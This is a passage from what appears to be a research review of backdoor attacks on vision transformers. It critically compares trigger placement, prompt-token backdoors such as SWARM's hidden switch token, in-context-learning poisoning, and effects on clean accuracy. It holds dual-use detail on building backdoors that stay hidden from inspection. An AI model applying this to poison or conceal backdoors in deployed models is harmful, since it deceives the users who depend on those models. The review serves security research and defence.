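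In the reverse experiment, a faint trigger learned in the top left corner was highly effective only in the top row and the left column. Position embeddings could explain this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a trained ViT has similar position embeddings for patches in the same row or column. A model that had learned to associate the trigger with the corner's embedding would then respond more readily to it in that row and column, but nobody has tested this explanation on a backdoored model.

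An attacker who can use only one training location therefore does better with a central one. This reason for choosing the centre differs from AIBA's because it concerns how widely the finished backdoor works, and it would apply even if the centre of the image received no more attention than the edges.

### Training with several locations

When every poisoned image has the trigger in the same patch, the model could learn to associate the trigger with the target class wherever it appears or only in that patch, since both rules fit the training data equally well. Varying the trigger's patch across images makes the second rule less useful.

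Liu and colleagues tested this with the faint trigger, placing it in one of two patches in each poisoned picture. They tried three pairs of patches on the diagonal of the grid, all away from the corners. The mean ASR was about 90%, which is 10.4 points higher than with the single central patch.

With two opposite corners, the mean ASR was 68.8%, 11 points lower than with the single central patch but probably much higher than with one corner. A trigger that worked perfectly in the 27 patches of the top row and left column, and nowhere else, would have a mean ASR of only 14%.

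For the PASTA attack, Liu and colleagues used nine trigger locations: the centre, the middle of each quarter of the picture, and the four corners. Only a sixth of the poisoned pictures had the trigger in a corner, because training there spread the effect less widely. PASTA's trigger is so faint that a single location would probably not have been enough to achieve the attack's high mean ASR. However, they did not repeat the full attack with one location, so it isn't clear how much using nine contributed.

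### Problems with the CNN comparison

The CNN with a mean of about 10% was very small, with three convolutional and two dense layers. A dense layer has a separate weight for each input, so if the last convolutional layer sends its grid of activations directly into one, the model has to learn the trigger's effect separately for every position. ResNets average the activations over the grid first, which discards most information about position. A failure to generalise in the small CNN may therefore be due more to its dense layers than to its convolutions.

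A mean success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 could mean that the trigger had no effect, if the test included pictures that already belonged to the target class, since each class makes up a tenth of the dataset. The 10% therefore doesn't show that the trigger worked in a tenth of the locations, but the difference from the ViT is still striking.

Liu and colleagues moved a 3 by 3 pixel trigger one pixel at a time through 900 positions in the CNN. In the ViT, they moved a 16 by 16 pixel trigger 16 pixels at a time, so it always filled exactly one input patch. This kind of movement is the most favourable for a ViT, because a shift of one pixel would have made the trigger straddle two or four patches.

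The paper's appendix repeats the experiment on a pre-trained ResNet-18 with ImageNet. The trigger was in the top left corner during training, and the researchers again moved it one pixel at a time. The mean ASR was 5.0% with a 3 by 3 pixel trigger and 10 steps in each direction, and 7.5% with a 9 by 9 pixel trigger and 30 steps. If each test covered the full square of positions, these means are equivalent to full success at about 5 of 100 positions and 68 of 900. The larger trigger would then have worked over an area of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, or a quarter of a ViT patch.

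ResNet-18 is a much better comparison than the small CNN, but the test still doesn't match the one for the ViT. One step on a ResNet's final 7 by 7 grid corresponds to 32 pixels. If the trigger moved by exactly 32 pixels, the network would compute nearly the same activations one position further along, apart from effects at the edges, and the final average would change little. The largest shift tested was slightly under 32 pixels. Smaller shifts change which pixels each filter combines when the network shrinks the grid, much as they change the contents of a ViT's patches.

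A fair experiment would move the trigger by 32 pixels in the ResNet and 16 in the ViT, and then by one pixel in both. It would use triggers of equal size and train both models with the trigger in the centre. The existing results show that a backdoor in ResNet-18 is sensitive to small shifts near a corner, but not how the two architectures compare when the trigger moves by a distance suited to each.

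### Why a plain patch did not transfer

The same paper contains results that seem to contradict its main finding. Liu and colleagues compared PASTA with older attacks on ViT-Base, including BadNets with a trigger that exactly filled one patch. Its ASR on ImageNet was 99.9% at the training location but averaged only 1.2% over all locations. Full success in one of the 196 patches adds 0.5 points to the mean, so 1.2% is equivalent to full success in about two patches.

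In the earlier experiment, a pasted trigger on an ImageNet ViT had a mean of 99.3%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference in the main text or the appendices. They do explain why BadViT, which also replaces the pixels of one patch, reached 99.8%. They think BadViT's pattern changes the picture so much that it inevitably works in many locations.

Their own measurements of the triggers don't support this as a general rule. The table gives the norm of the change to the picture and the mean ASR, for ImageNet and for a subset with ten classes:

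| Attack | Change, ten classes | Mean ASR, ten classes | Change, ImageNet | Mean ASR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 42.2 | 14.3% | 39.3 | 1.2% |
| BadViT | 42.0 | 100% | 208.6 | 99.8% |
| DBIA | 227.0 | 13.5% | 224.3 | 2.3% |

On the ten-class subset, BadNets and BadViT changed the picture by almost the same amount, but BadViT worked in every location and BadNets hardly worked outside its training location. DBIA made the largest change and had the lowest mean. Its trigger is also optimised to draw attention, so this optimisation doesn't guarantee that a trigger will work in every location.

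The training location may explain part of the contradiction. The 99.3% mean was for a trigger in the centre, and BadNets triggers are traditionally in a corner, but BadViT normally uses a corner too. The pattern could also matter. The earlier experiment used a random one, which is unlikely to occur in a photograph. A plain or regular square resembles parts of ordinary pictures, so the model might rely more on its position to recognise it. The attacks also train their models differently, and longer training on a single location could strengthen the link between the trigger and that location.

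To find the cause, Liu and colleagues could put the BadNets pattern and the random pattern in the same patch and train both models the same way. Until someone does this, the mean of 99.3% is best treated as specific to that trigger and training procedure. After training with the trigger in only one patch, a ViT can learn a backdoor that works in every patch or one that works almost nowhere else.

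### The same test in an object detector

If global attention alone made a trigger work anywhere, it should also do so in the object detector DETR. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR with triggers pasted in the top left of 640-by-640-pixel pictures, so that the backdoor would make the model label every object as a person. They then tested the trigger at 144 locations across the picture, 50 pixels apart.

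The mean attack success rate (ASR) was between 3.6% and 4.4% for triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide. A test on a larger dataset, with a bigger CNN under the transformer, gave a similar result. A BadNets trigger had an ASR of 85.2% at its training location but averaged 4.5% over the whole picture.

The backdoor in DETR tolerated small shifts from the trigger's training location much better than large ones. When Liu and colleagues moved a superimposed 50-pixel trigger near the corner in steps of two, three or four pixels, the mean ASR was about 83% at every step size. There was no sign that the trigger had to line up with a grid.

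Training with two locations raised the mean over the whole picture from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair. The trigger still worked mainly near where it had appeared in training. When the two locations were far apart, it often failed between them and elsewhere.

DETR's transformer relates all parts of the picture to one another, so these results suggest that global attention alone doesn't explain the ViT's 99.3%, though it may still contribute. DETR's tokens come from a CNN and contain information from overlapping areas, so a moved trigger doesn't produce exactly the same token. The single-location tests also used a corner, where the faint trigger spread least in the ViT. Finally, a detector has to track where objects are to draw boxes around them, which may make it more likely to tie a trigger to its position.

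## Backdoors in added prompt tokens and in-context examples

Most of the attacks described so far rely on poisoned training data or altered weights. Transformers have two more entry points. Self-attention works with any number of tokens, so an attacker can add tokens that don't come from the picture. Some ViTs also take example pictures as instructions, and a backdoor in such a model can depend on the task the examples show. A standard CNN classifier has neither entry point, because its input is a grid of pixels with no place for an extra vector, and its final layer fixes its task.

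### Visual prompt tuning

Extra tokens have an ordinary use. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, used them to adapt a large ViT to new tasks cheaply. They froze the model's weights and inserted a few learned vectors, called prompt tokens, next to the class token and the patch tokens. The first layer then computes

[x₁, Z₁, E₁] = L₁([x₀, P, E₀])

where x is the class token, E the patch tokens, P the prompt tokens and Z the first layer's output for them. Training changes only P and a new final linear layer.

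With 50 prompt tokens, ViT-Base processes 247 tokens instead of 197. The prompts contain 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, or about 0.04% of the model's weights, so a company can store a single ViT and a small file of prompts for each task. A deeper variant adds new prompts at every layer, which brings their size to 0.53% of the model's weights. This variant was more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model on 20 of 24 tasks, while adding prompts only at the input was more accurate than fine-tuning on nine.

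Prompt tokens have no position embedding, so their order makes no difference. Jia and colleagues found no obvious equivalent of these tokens for CNNs, so they surrounded the image with a border of learned pixels instead.

A prompt token is the same vector for every image when it enters the first layer, but the attention it receives depends on the image. A prompt could therefore have little effect on ordinary images and a strong effect on images that contain a trigger.

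### A token that switches the backdoor on

In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built SWARM, an attack controlled by one extra prompt token called the switch token. The attacker is a cloud provider that trains the prompts for a customer and then runs the model. Without the switch token, the model classifies all images normally, including those with the trigger. When the provider adds the token, the model assigns images with the trigger to the target class.

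The trigger δ is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel value by at most 4 steps. The attacker learns it together with the ordinary prompts P and the switch token S, using three losses. In the first two, ℓ is the usual classification loss, y the correct label and t the target label:

- The clean loss, ℓ(P, x, y) + ℓ(P, x + δ, y), asks for correct labels with and without the trigger. It adjusts P and δ.
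- The backdoor loss, ℓ(P, S, x, y) + ℓ(P, S, x + δ, t), applies when the switch token is present. It adjusts S and δ, and leaves P alone.
- The distillation loss, ‖F(P, x) − F(P, S, x)‖, compares the model's final features F for a clean picture with and without the switch token. It adjusts S to keep them close.

Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on 17 tasks from VTAB-1k, a benchmark with only 1,000 training pictures per task. The tasks range from recognising pets to counting objects. The model was a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, with 50 ordinary prompt tokens. For comparison, the researchers ran four older attacks in which they also trained only the prompts. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks:

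| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | – |
| SWARM, switch on | 60.0% | 97.9% |
| SSBA | 55.2% | 96.3% |
| BadNets | 52.6% | 88.5% |
| Blended | 51.8% | 84.8% |
| WaNet | 47.6% | 58.7% |

With the switch off, accuracy was 61.5% on clean pictures, the same as without an attack, and 60.8% on triggered pictures. But on KITTI, a task about distances in street scenes, the trigger lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 62.6% even with the switch off.

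SWARM's advantage in clean accuracy seems to come mainly from the distillation loss. With the switch on, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.4% with this loss and 69.8% without it, compared with 77.3% for the unattacked model and 67.6% for BadNets. The loss doesn't explain SWARM's high ASR, which was slightly higher without it (98.1% compared with 97.0%). The optimised trigger is a more likely explanation, since BadNets and WaNet use fixed triggers.

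A customer who tests the service while the switch is off can't find the backdoor, because the model doesn't have one then. A provider that controls the whole service doesn't need a backdoor in the model, since it could run a separate program that recognises the trigger and returns the target label. But an inspector would be less likely to notice the switch token than a separate program, because the token looks like any other prompt token and takes up only 768 numbers. A customer who trains the prompts and runs the model without the provider avoids this attack.

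The switch also works on architectures other than the standard ViT. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 97.7% on Swin and 96.6% on ConvNeXt, a CNN, compared with 97.0% on the ViT. ConvNeXt lost no clean accuracy with the switch on. These results give no sign that transformers are easier to attack in this way, although they accept additional tokens more naturally than CNNs do.

### Later attacks on prompts and frozen models

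Other attackers supply only one part of the system. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) puts the backdoor in the visual prompt and finds that the attack can become much weaker when the trigger is far from the prompt. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) extends the threat from classifiers to object detectors.

The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes methods in which a small network generates new prompt tokens for each picture, instead of using the same ones for every picture. In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in such a network. Their attack, VIPER, targets users who download the network as a plug-in advertised as improving accuracy. It adds eight tokens at each of three layers of a frozen ViT-Base.

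Across six datasets, VIPER had an average ASR of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of 87.8%. An attack with fixed prompts had the same ASR but a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between the normal task and the backdoor, since fixed prompts use the same parameters for both. However, they don't report the accuracy of fixed prompts without a backdoor, so VIPER's generated prompts may simply be better at the normal task. The SWARM experiments do include that control, and there a backdoor in fixed prompts lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points.

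The comparison with SWARM is only partly new evidence. For three of the six datasets, SWARM's accuracy and ASR match the 2024 figures to two decimal places, so the researchers probably copied them. On the other three, its ASR was between 97.6% and 99.95%, which supports the original result. On one of these three, a set of food pictures, SWARM's clean accuracy was only 57.1%, compared with 76.6% for the simpler fixed-prompt attack, so SWARM may not preserve accuracy equally well on every task.

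Liu, Zhao and colleagues also argue that a defender can't remove VIPER's backdoor without losing the plug-in's benefit. The ASR stayed near 100% after they pruned 90% of the plug-in's weights. But about 94% of the plug-in's weights were already almost zero, so removing the smallest 90% would have changed very little. A user can more simply remove the backdoor by deleting the plug-in, because the ViT itself is unaltered.

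This remedy fails if the backdoor is in the frozen model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) considered a supplier who provides the model and lets users train their own prompts. The supplier can't know these prompts in advance, so the attack alternates between learning a prompt on similar data, as the user would, and retraining the model so that this prompt and a trigger together produce the target class.

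BadBone tests the attack on three ResNets, using a learned border as the prompt and a small white square as the trigger. On ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.7% once the user had learned a prompt. On ImageNet pictures without a prompt, the trigger had no measurable effect. The attack also worked when the user chose a prompt of a different shape. BadBone shows that prompts can activate a backdoor in a CNN too, but it doesn't test whether a ViT would be more or less vulnerable.

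Two changes in accuracy could make a user suspicious. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a user would notice by comparing it with the published model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a prompt rose from 51.6% to 91.0%, because the attacker had also trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, though a user might see this improvement as a reason to choose the model. The attack also requires the supplier to guess the user's task fairly well. When the attacker prepared the model with images of faces instead, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%, but clean accuracy was only 11.5%, little better than chance.

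### How example pictures define a task

The second entry point exists in ViTs that produce pictures instead of class labels. During training, the model receives a two-by-two grid of pictures. Each row contains an input and the correct output for some task, such as a dark photograph and a brighter version of it. Random parts of the two outputs are blank, and the model is trained to fill them in. The visible parts of the grid show what kind of change to make.

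To use the model, a person puts a complete example pair in the top row and a new input in the bottom row, leaving the last picture blank. If the example shows a rainy photograph and the same scene without rain, the model removes the rain from the new photograph. This process is called in-context learning, and it works without changing the model's weights or naming the task.

In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked a pre-trained ViT-Large of this kind. Their attacker has access to the model's weights and training data, retrains it for five to ten epochs and publishes the result for others to download. In each poisoned training example, the attacker leaves the pair in the top row clean, puts a green square in the corner of the second input and replaces that input's correct output with a plain green picture. Once someone is using the published model, the attacker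 needs to control only the new input, because the example pair can come from the user.

The researchers poisoned 25% of the data for one task and found that lower rates had little effect. For brightening dark photographs, 25% was 121 pictures, which they report as 0.06% of the training data because they include all the data from the model's original training. The 25% figure is more useful for judging how much poisoned data the attack needs.

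### Damage with and without the trigger

An ASR doesn't suit this model, since its output is a picture that can be more or less wrong. The researchers instead measured performance on each task. Segmentation means dividing a picture into labelled regions, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, with 1 as a perfect result. For brightening, rain removal and noise removal, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the output is closer to the correct picture. A fall of 10 decibels (dB) means that the mean squared error is ten times as large. For depth, the table gives the error, so lower is better. Each of the last three columns shows a model with a backdoor in one task, first without the trigger and then with it:

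| Task tested | Unattacked model | Backdoor in segmentation | Backdoor in brightening | Backdoor in rain removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| Brightening (dB) | 22.3 | 21.6 → 15.0 | 22.0 → 12.8 | 22.3 → 18.2 |
| Rain removal (dB) | 27.0 | 26.1 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 21.7 | 25.7 → 11.9 |
| Noise removal (dB) | 22.9 | 21.0 → 13.2 | 21.9 → 16.2 | 21.7 → 15.1 |
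| Depth (error) | 0.28 | 0.32 → 1.10 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Outlining one object | 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.76 |

Each backdoor worked on its own task. With the trigger, the segmentation score fell by about 90%, and the squared error in rain removal became about 24 times as large. Without the trigger, the models performed almost normally on their tasks. The brightening results are less certain than the others because they come from only 15 test pictures.

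Limiting the backdoor to one task worked less well. The segmentation backdoor also ruined depth estimation and single-object outlining, a task the model had never trained on. Abad and colleagues suggest that a backdoor spreads to similar tasks for the same reason that the model can perform new tasks. The other two backdoors left segmentation and object outlining intact, which shows that the green square alone does not disrupt these tasks.

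The green square itself could account for part of the damage in the three tasks measured in decibels. A model that removes noise correctly should leave the square in place, so if the researchers compared its output with a picture without the square, the score would fall even without a backdoor. For a mid-grey picture, a green square covering a tenth of the area limits the PSNR to about 16 dB, even if every other pixel is perfect. Testing the unattacked model on pictures with the square would show how much of the damage comes from the backdoor.

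### Extending the backdoor to other tasks

To make the backdoor work on any task, the researchers poisoned two tasks, one after the other. They tried every ordered pair of three tasks, which gave six models. When they poisoned segmentation first and rain removal second, the trigger damaged all six reported tasks. The depth error rose from 0.33 to 2.40, and on another depth measure, the error with the trigger was nearly 15 times that of the unattacked model. The score for outlining an object fell from 0.63 to 0.

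Three of the six models could no longer outline objects when the trigger was present, and the other three were almost unaffected. Segmentation was among the poisoned tasks in all three failures, but poisoning rain removal before segmentation left object outlining intact. Poisoning segmentation alone reduced the outlining score to 0.02, so the choice and order of tasks seem to matter more than their number. One of the three models that failed, with brightening poisoned before segmentation, would also be easy to notice because its PSNR for rain removal was only 15.7 dB even without the trigger.

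A user who downloads such a model can't avoid the backdoor by choosing a better example pair. Abad and colleagues tried 485 clean pairs with the brightening backdoor, and the PSNR with the trigger stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5 dB. Retraining helped more, but how much depended on the task. After five epochs on all the clean segmentation data, the trigger still reduced the segmentation score by 73%.

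## Attack success and clean accuracy across architectures and datasets

With enough poisoned images, attacks on ViTs usually reach a high attack success rate (ASR) easily, so they differ more in their effect on clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared PASTA with seven older attacks on ImageNet. All but one had an ASR above 96%, but the change in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.7 percentage points to a loss of 7.1.

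### The attacks side by side

The table sets these results beside others that include clean accuracy before and after the attack. Yuan and colleagues ran BadViT on DeiT and LeViT, and Guo and colleagues ran the erosion attack AGEB. The AIBA figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the Hidden Trigger figures from Subramanya and colleagues. The two ResNet rows, included for comparison, come from Gong and colleagues, who optimised a trigger to activate one neuron of a CNN. The other rows come from Liu and colleagues. A dash means the poisoning rate is unclear or the attack changes the model's weights directly. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

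| Dataset | Model | Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | Change (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DeiT-T | BadViT | 10% | 72.0% → 72.2% | +0.2 | 100% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | BadViT | 10% | 79.7% → 79.2% | −0.5 | 100% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B | BadViT | 10% | 81.7% → 81.0% | −0.7 | 100% |
| ImageNet | LeViT-128 | BadViT | 10% | 78.0% → 76.6% | −1.4 | 100% |
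| ImageNet | LeViT-256 | BadViT | 10% | 81.4% → 80.0% | −1.5 | 100% |
| ImageNet | LeViT-384 | BadViT | 10% | 82.4% → 81.2% | −1.2 | 100% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B | AIBA | – | 81.8% → 81.5% | −0.3 | 99.97% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | Hidden Trigger | 0.05% | 79.1% → 79.0% | −0.1 | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | BadNets, one patch | – | 77.3% → 70.2% | −7.1 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | WaNet | – | 77.3% → 78.0% | +0.7 | 96.7% |
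| ImageNet | ViT-Base | BadViT | – | 77.3% → 78.0% | +0.7 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | TrojViT | – | 77.3% → 79.0% | +1.7 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | PASTA | 1% | 77.3% → 73.4% | −4.0 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | BadNets, one patch | – | 98.1% → 94.8% | −3.2 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | BadViT | – | 98.1% → 93.2% | −4.9 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | PASTA | 2% | 98.1% → 97.6% | −0.5 | 99.9% |
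| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | AGEB | 5% | 98.6% → 98.6% | 0.0 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Optimised trigger | 5% | 91.9% → 88.9% | −3.0 | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | BadNets, one patch | – | 90.7% → 85.3% | −5.4 | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | BadViT | – | 90.7% → 86.7% | −4.0 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | PASTA | 2% | 90.7% → 91.0% | +0.3 | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | Optimised trigger | 0.5% | 79.1% → 74.9% | −4.2 | 99.9% |
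| GTSRB | ViT-Base | AGEB | – | 96.8% → 94.2% | −2.6 | 97.8% |
| Imagenette | ViT-Base | AGEB | – | 99.6% → 98.3% | −1.3 | 95.1% |

Megatron is missing because Gong and colleagues report the clean accuracy of the ViT-Base on which they designed the trigger, but not of the unattacked DeiT. The backdoored DeiT models had clean accuracies of 96.4% on CIFAR-10, 95.1% on GTSRB, 87.3% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

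### Differences between architectures

BadViT offers the best comparison of architectures because Yuan and colleagues trained all six models for one epoch on the same dataset, with the same poisoning rate. The LeViT models lost 1.2 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy, while the DeiT models ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.2.

The difference between the two families may have little to do with the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the published original, not with a copy fine-tuned for one epoch on clean images. That epoch can itself raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the fine-tuning suits the model's original training. The results for DeiT-T suggest that fine-tuning produced a small gain. Its clean accuracy was between 72.2% and 72.5% with BadViT triggers of four sizes, compared with 72.0% for the original.

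Clean accuracy also depended on the trigger. On DeiT-T, it was 1.4 points lower with a white square than with BadViT's trigger in the same patch. A trigger that is easier to learn should reduce clean accuracy less, because the model is less likely to misclassify clean images as triggered ones. On DeiT-S, however, BadViT's advantage was only 0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested PASTA on four other transformers, including BEiT, a ViT that learns during pre-training to predict the content of hidden patches. Here the ASR is an average over all possible trigger locations:

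| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Change (points) | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 98.5% → 96.4% | −2.1 | 99.97% |
| BEiT-Base | 97.9% → 92.0% | −5.9 | 99.6% |
| CaiT-XXSmall | 95.2% → 94.0% | −1.2 | 99.98% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 92.6% → 91.4% | −1.2 | 99.4% |

PASTA works on all four models, but BEiT lost almost five times as much accuracy as CaiT or DeiT. The supplement doesn't name the dataset. The accuracies are too high for the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and the models may not have been tested on the same dataset. All the figures for CaiT and DeiT are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be in a test on 500 images, such as ten ImageNet classes with 50 validation images each. The figures for ViT-Large and BEiT's clean accuracy before the attack don't fit this pattern. The larger losses could therefore come from the dataset as much as from the architecture.

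The two ResNets lost 3.0 and 4.2 points of clean accuracy, which is within the range for ViTs. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures provide no evidence that a backdoor reduces clean accuracy more or less in a transformer than in a CNN.

### The same attack on different datasets

Liu and colleagues used a pre-trained ViT-Base for four datasets, including the subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

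| Attack | ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one patch | −7.1 | −7.8 | −3.2 | −5.4 |
| WaNet | +0.7 | −4.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| DBIA | −3.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| BadViT | +0.7 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −4.0 |
| TrojViT | +1.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| PASTA | −4.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

No dataset consistently had the largest loss in clean accuracy. BadViT caused no measurable loss on ImageNet but almost five points on CIFAR-10, and PASTA showed the reverse pattern. The number of classes doesn't explain this, because BadViT lost only 0.8 points on the other dataset with ten classes. BadViT's loss on CIFAR-10 may also vary between experiments. When Yuan and colleagues used the BadViT trigger on CIFAR-10 with DeiT-T, clean accuracy was 94.2%. They give no figure for an unattacked model, but Guo and colleagues measured 94.7% for theirs, which would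 make the loss about half a point.

The Hidden Trigger attack had the worst results in this comparison. It reduced clean accuracy by 8.5 to 16.5 points, depending on the dataset, and had an ASR of only 70% to 83%. Subramanya and colleagues found that the same kind of attack barely changed the accuracy of a ViT-Base, but they trained only the last layer, which limited how much accuracy could fall.

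The same loss in percentage points is easier to notice when the unattacked model makes few mistakes. On CIFAR-10, BadViT raised the error rate from 1.9% to 6.8%, about three and a half times as high. PASTA's loss on ImageNet was only slightly smaller in points, but it raised the error rate by less than a fifth, from 22.7% to 26.6%. On 200 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a user would expect about 4 mistakes from the unattacked model and 14 from the one with BadViT. On 200 ImageNet pictures, the user would expect about 45 mistakes without PASTA and 53 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A user who suspects a backdoor therefore needs many more test pictures for a hard task than for an easy one.

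### How reliable the differences are

The gain of 1.7 points with TrojViT is suspicious. It's hard to see how changing a few hundred weights to add a backdoor could correct almost 2% of the model's answers on clean images. In the original experiments by Zheng and colleagues, TrojViT lowered clean accuracy by up to 0.7 points. The model that Liu and colleagues attacked with TrojViT was probably more accurate from the start than the clean model they used for comparison. Subramanya and colleagues measured 79.1% for an unattacked ViT-Base, close to the 79.0% with TrojViT. If 79.1% were the right baseline, PASTA's loss on ImageNet would be 5.7 points instead of 4.0, and BadViT's gain of 0.7 would become a loss of 1.1.

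The choice of test images can't explain these differences. If Liu and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it would typically shift an accuracy of 77% by only about 0.2 points. On the subset, with 500 images, the shift would be almost one point. Training is a more likely cause, since two runs with different random choices or a different number of epochs can produce noticeably different models. Most of the published figures seem to come from single runs, so we can't calculate the size of this effect. Differences of one or two points between attacks may well be due to this variation in training.

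PASTA's accuracy loss on ImageNet is uncertain. In their text, Liu and colleagues give this loss, the largest on the four datasets, as 2.96 points and the average as 0.99, but the accuracies in their table imply 3.96 and 1.24. Replacing 3.96 with 2.96 brings the average to 0.99, so either one of the two ImageNet accuracies is misprinted by one point or the subtraction is wrong.

Clean baselines vary even more between research groups. On CIFAR-10, an unattacked ViT reached 98.6% accuracy in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 98.1% in Liu and colleagues', and only 89.8% in the study by Gong and colleagues that also attacked the ResNets. On Imagenette, the clean ViT reached 99.6% in Guo and colleagues' experiments and 89.6% in Gong and colleagues'. These gaps are larger than the accuracy lost to almost any attack in the first table, so only changes within one experiment are meaningful. A backdoored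 model with 94% accuracy could be well below the clean baseline in one paper and above it in another.

Even within one experiment, a drop in clean accuracy may not come from the backdoor. Gong and colleagues ran BadNets on a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 pictures out of 50,000. The ASR was 1.3%, so there was effectively no backdoor, yet clean accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 79.1% for the unattacked model. Fifty altered pictures could hardly have caused a loss of 5.5 points. The poisoned models must have been trained differently or for less time than the clean one, so the 4.2-point loss in the first table for the optimised trigger on ResNet-34 probably has little to do with the trigger.

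The experiments with Megatron contain similar irregularities. The same attack on CIFAR-10, with the same ASR of 96.03%, has a clean accuracy of 96.4% in one of the paper's tables and 95.4% in others. WaNet had a clean accuracy of 83.2% on CIFAR-10 when Gong and colleagues tried to redirect pictures from a single class, and 97.6% when they tried to redirect pictures from all classes. On GTSRB, the figures were 81.8% and 99.1%. WaNet hardly worked in any of these four cases, so a successful backdoor can't have caused the difference. Failing to learn the trigger could have lowered clean accuracy somewhat, but there would have to be a reason why this happened only with pictures from a single class.

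### The effect of longer training

When the ASR is already close to 100%, further training can only make a backdoored model worse for the attacker. Yuan and colleagues trained the DeiT models with BadViT for ten epochs, and clean accuracy kept falling:

| Model | Unattacked | After one epoch | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.0% | 72.2% | 67.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
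| DeiT-B | 81.7% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

Yuan and colleagues believe that the models overfit to the target class. A tenth of the training pictures were labeled "bullfrog", although only about one ImageNet picture in a thousand shows a bullfrog, so a model might predict that class too often. If this explained the whole drop in clean accuracy, DeiT-S would classify roughly 7% of clean pictures as bullfrogs, which a user could notice by counting the model's predictions.

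Ordinary overfitting could also explain the loss of accuracy. The DeiT models were already trained on ImageNet, and further training with a simpler recipe than the original could gradually reduce their accuracy even without poisoned pictures. Training them for ten epochs on clean data would separate the two explanations, but Yuan and colleagues show no results for this. Counting the clean pictures that each model assigns to the bullfrog class would also help.

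The BadViT attacker can't choose the number of epochs, but the backdoor is complete after the first one. A victim who checks accuracy on clean images after each epoch would see it fall and stop early. Keeping the version with the highest clean accuracy, which is normal practice, would therefore give the victim a backdoored model with almost no visible loss of accuracy.

### When the loss falls on one class

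Very heavy poisoning has a different effect in clean-label attacks. The table shows the clean accuracy of DeiT-T when Yuan and colleagues put the BadViT trigger on an increasing share of the target class:

| Share of the target class with the trigger | Cats and dogs | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 90.4% |
| 70% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
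| 90% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 87.3% |
| 100% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the poisoned share of the target class from 10% to 90% lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the 500 remaining clean images were enough for the model to learn that class. When the whole class was poisoned, clean accuracy fell by close to the class's share of all images, both on CIFAR-10 and on cats and dogs.

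An attacker has no reason to go this far, because the ASR was already at least 99.1% on all three datasets when 30% of the class had the trigger. The damage would matter more to an attacker who can't control the proportion, for instance because the victim collects only a few pictures of the target class from elsewhere.

The STL-10 column also contains an unexplained gap. Clean accuracy was 98.5% when the attacker changed the labels, eight points higher than in the mildest clean-label attack. On the other two datasets, the two kinds of attack differed by no more than 0.3 points. If 10% refers to the target class, the clean-label attack altered far fewer pictures, so it should have lowered clean accuracy less.

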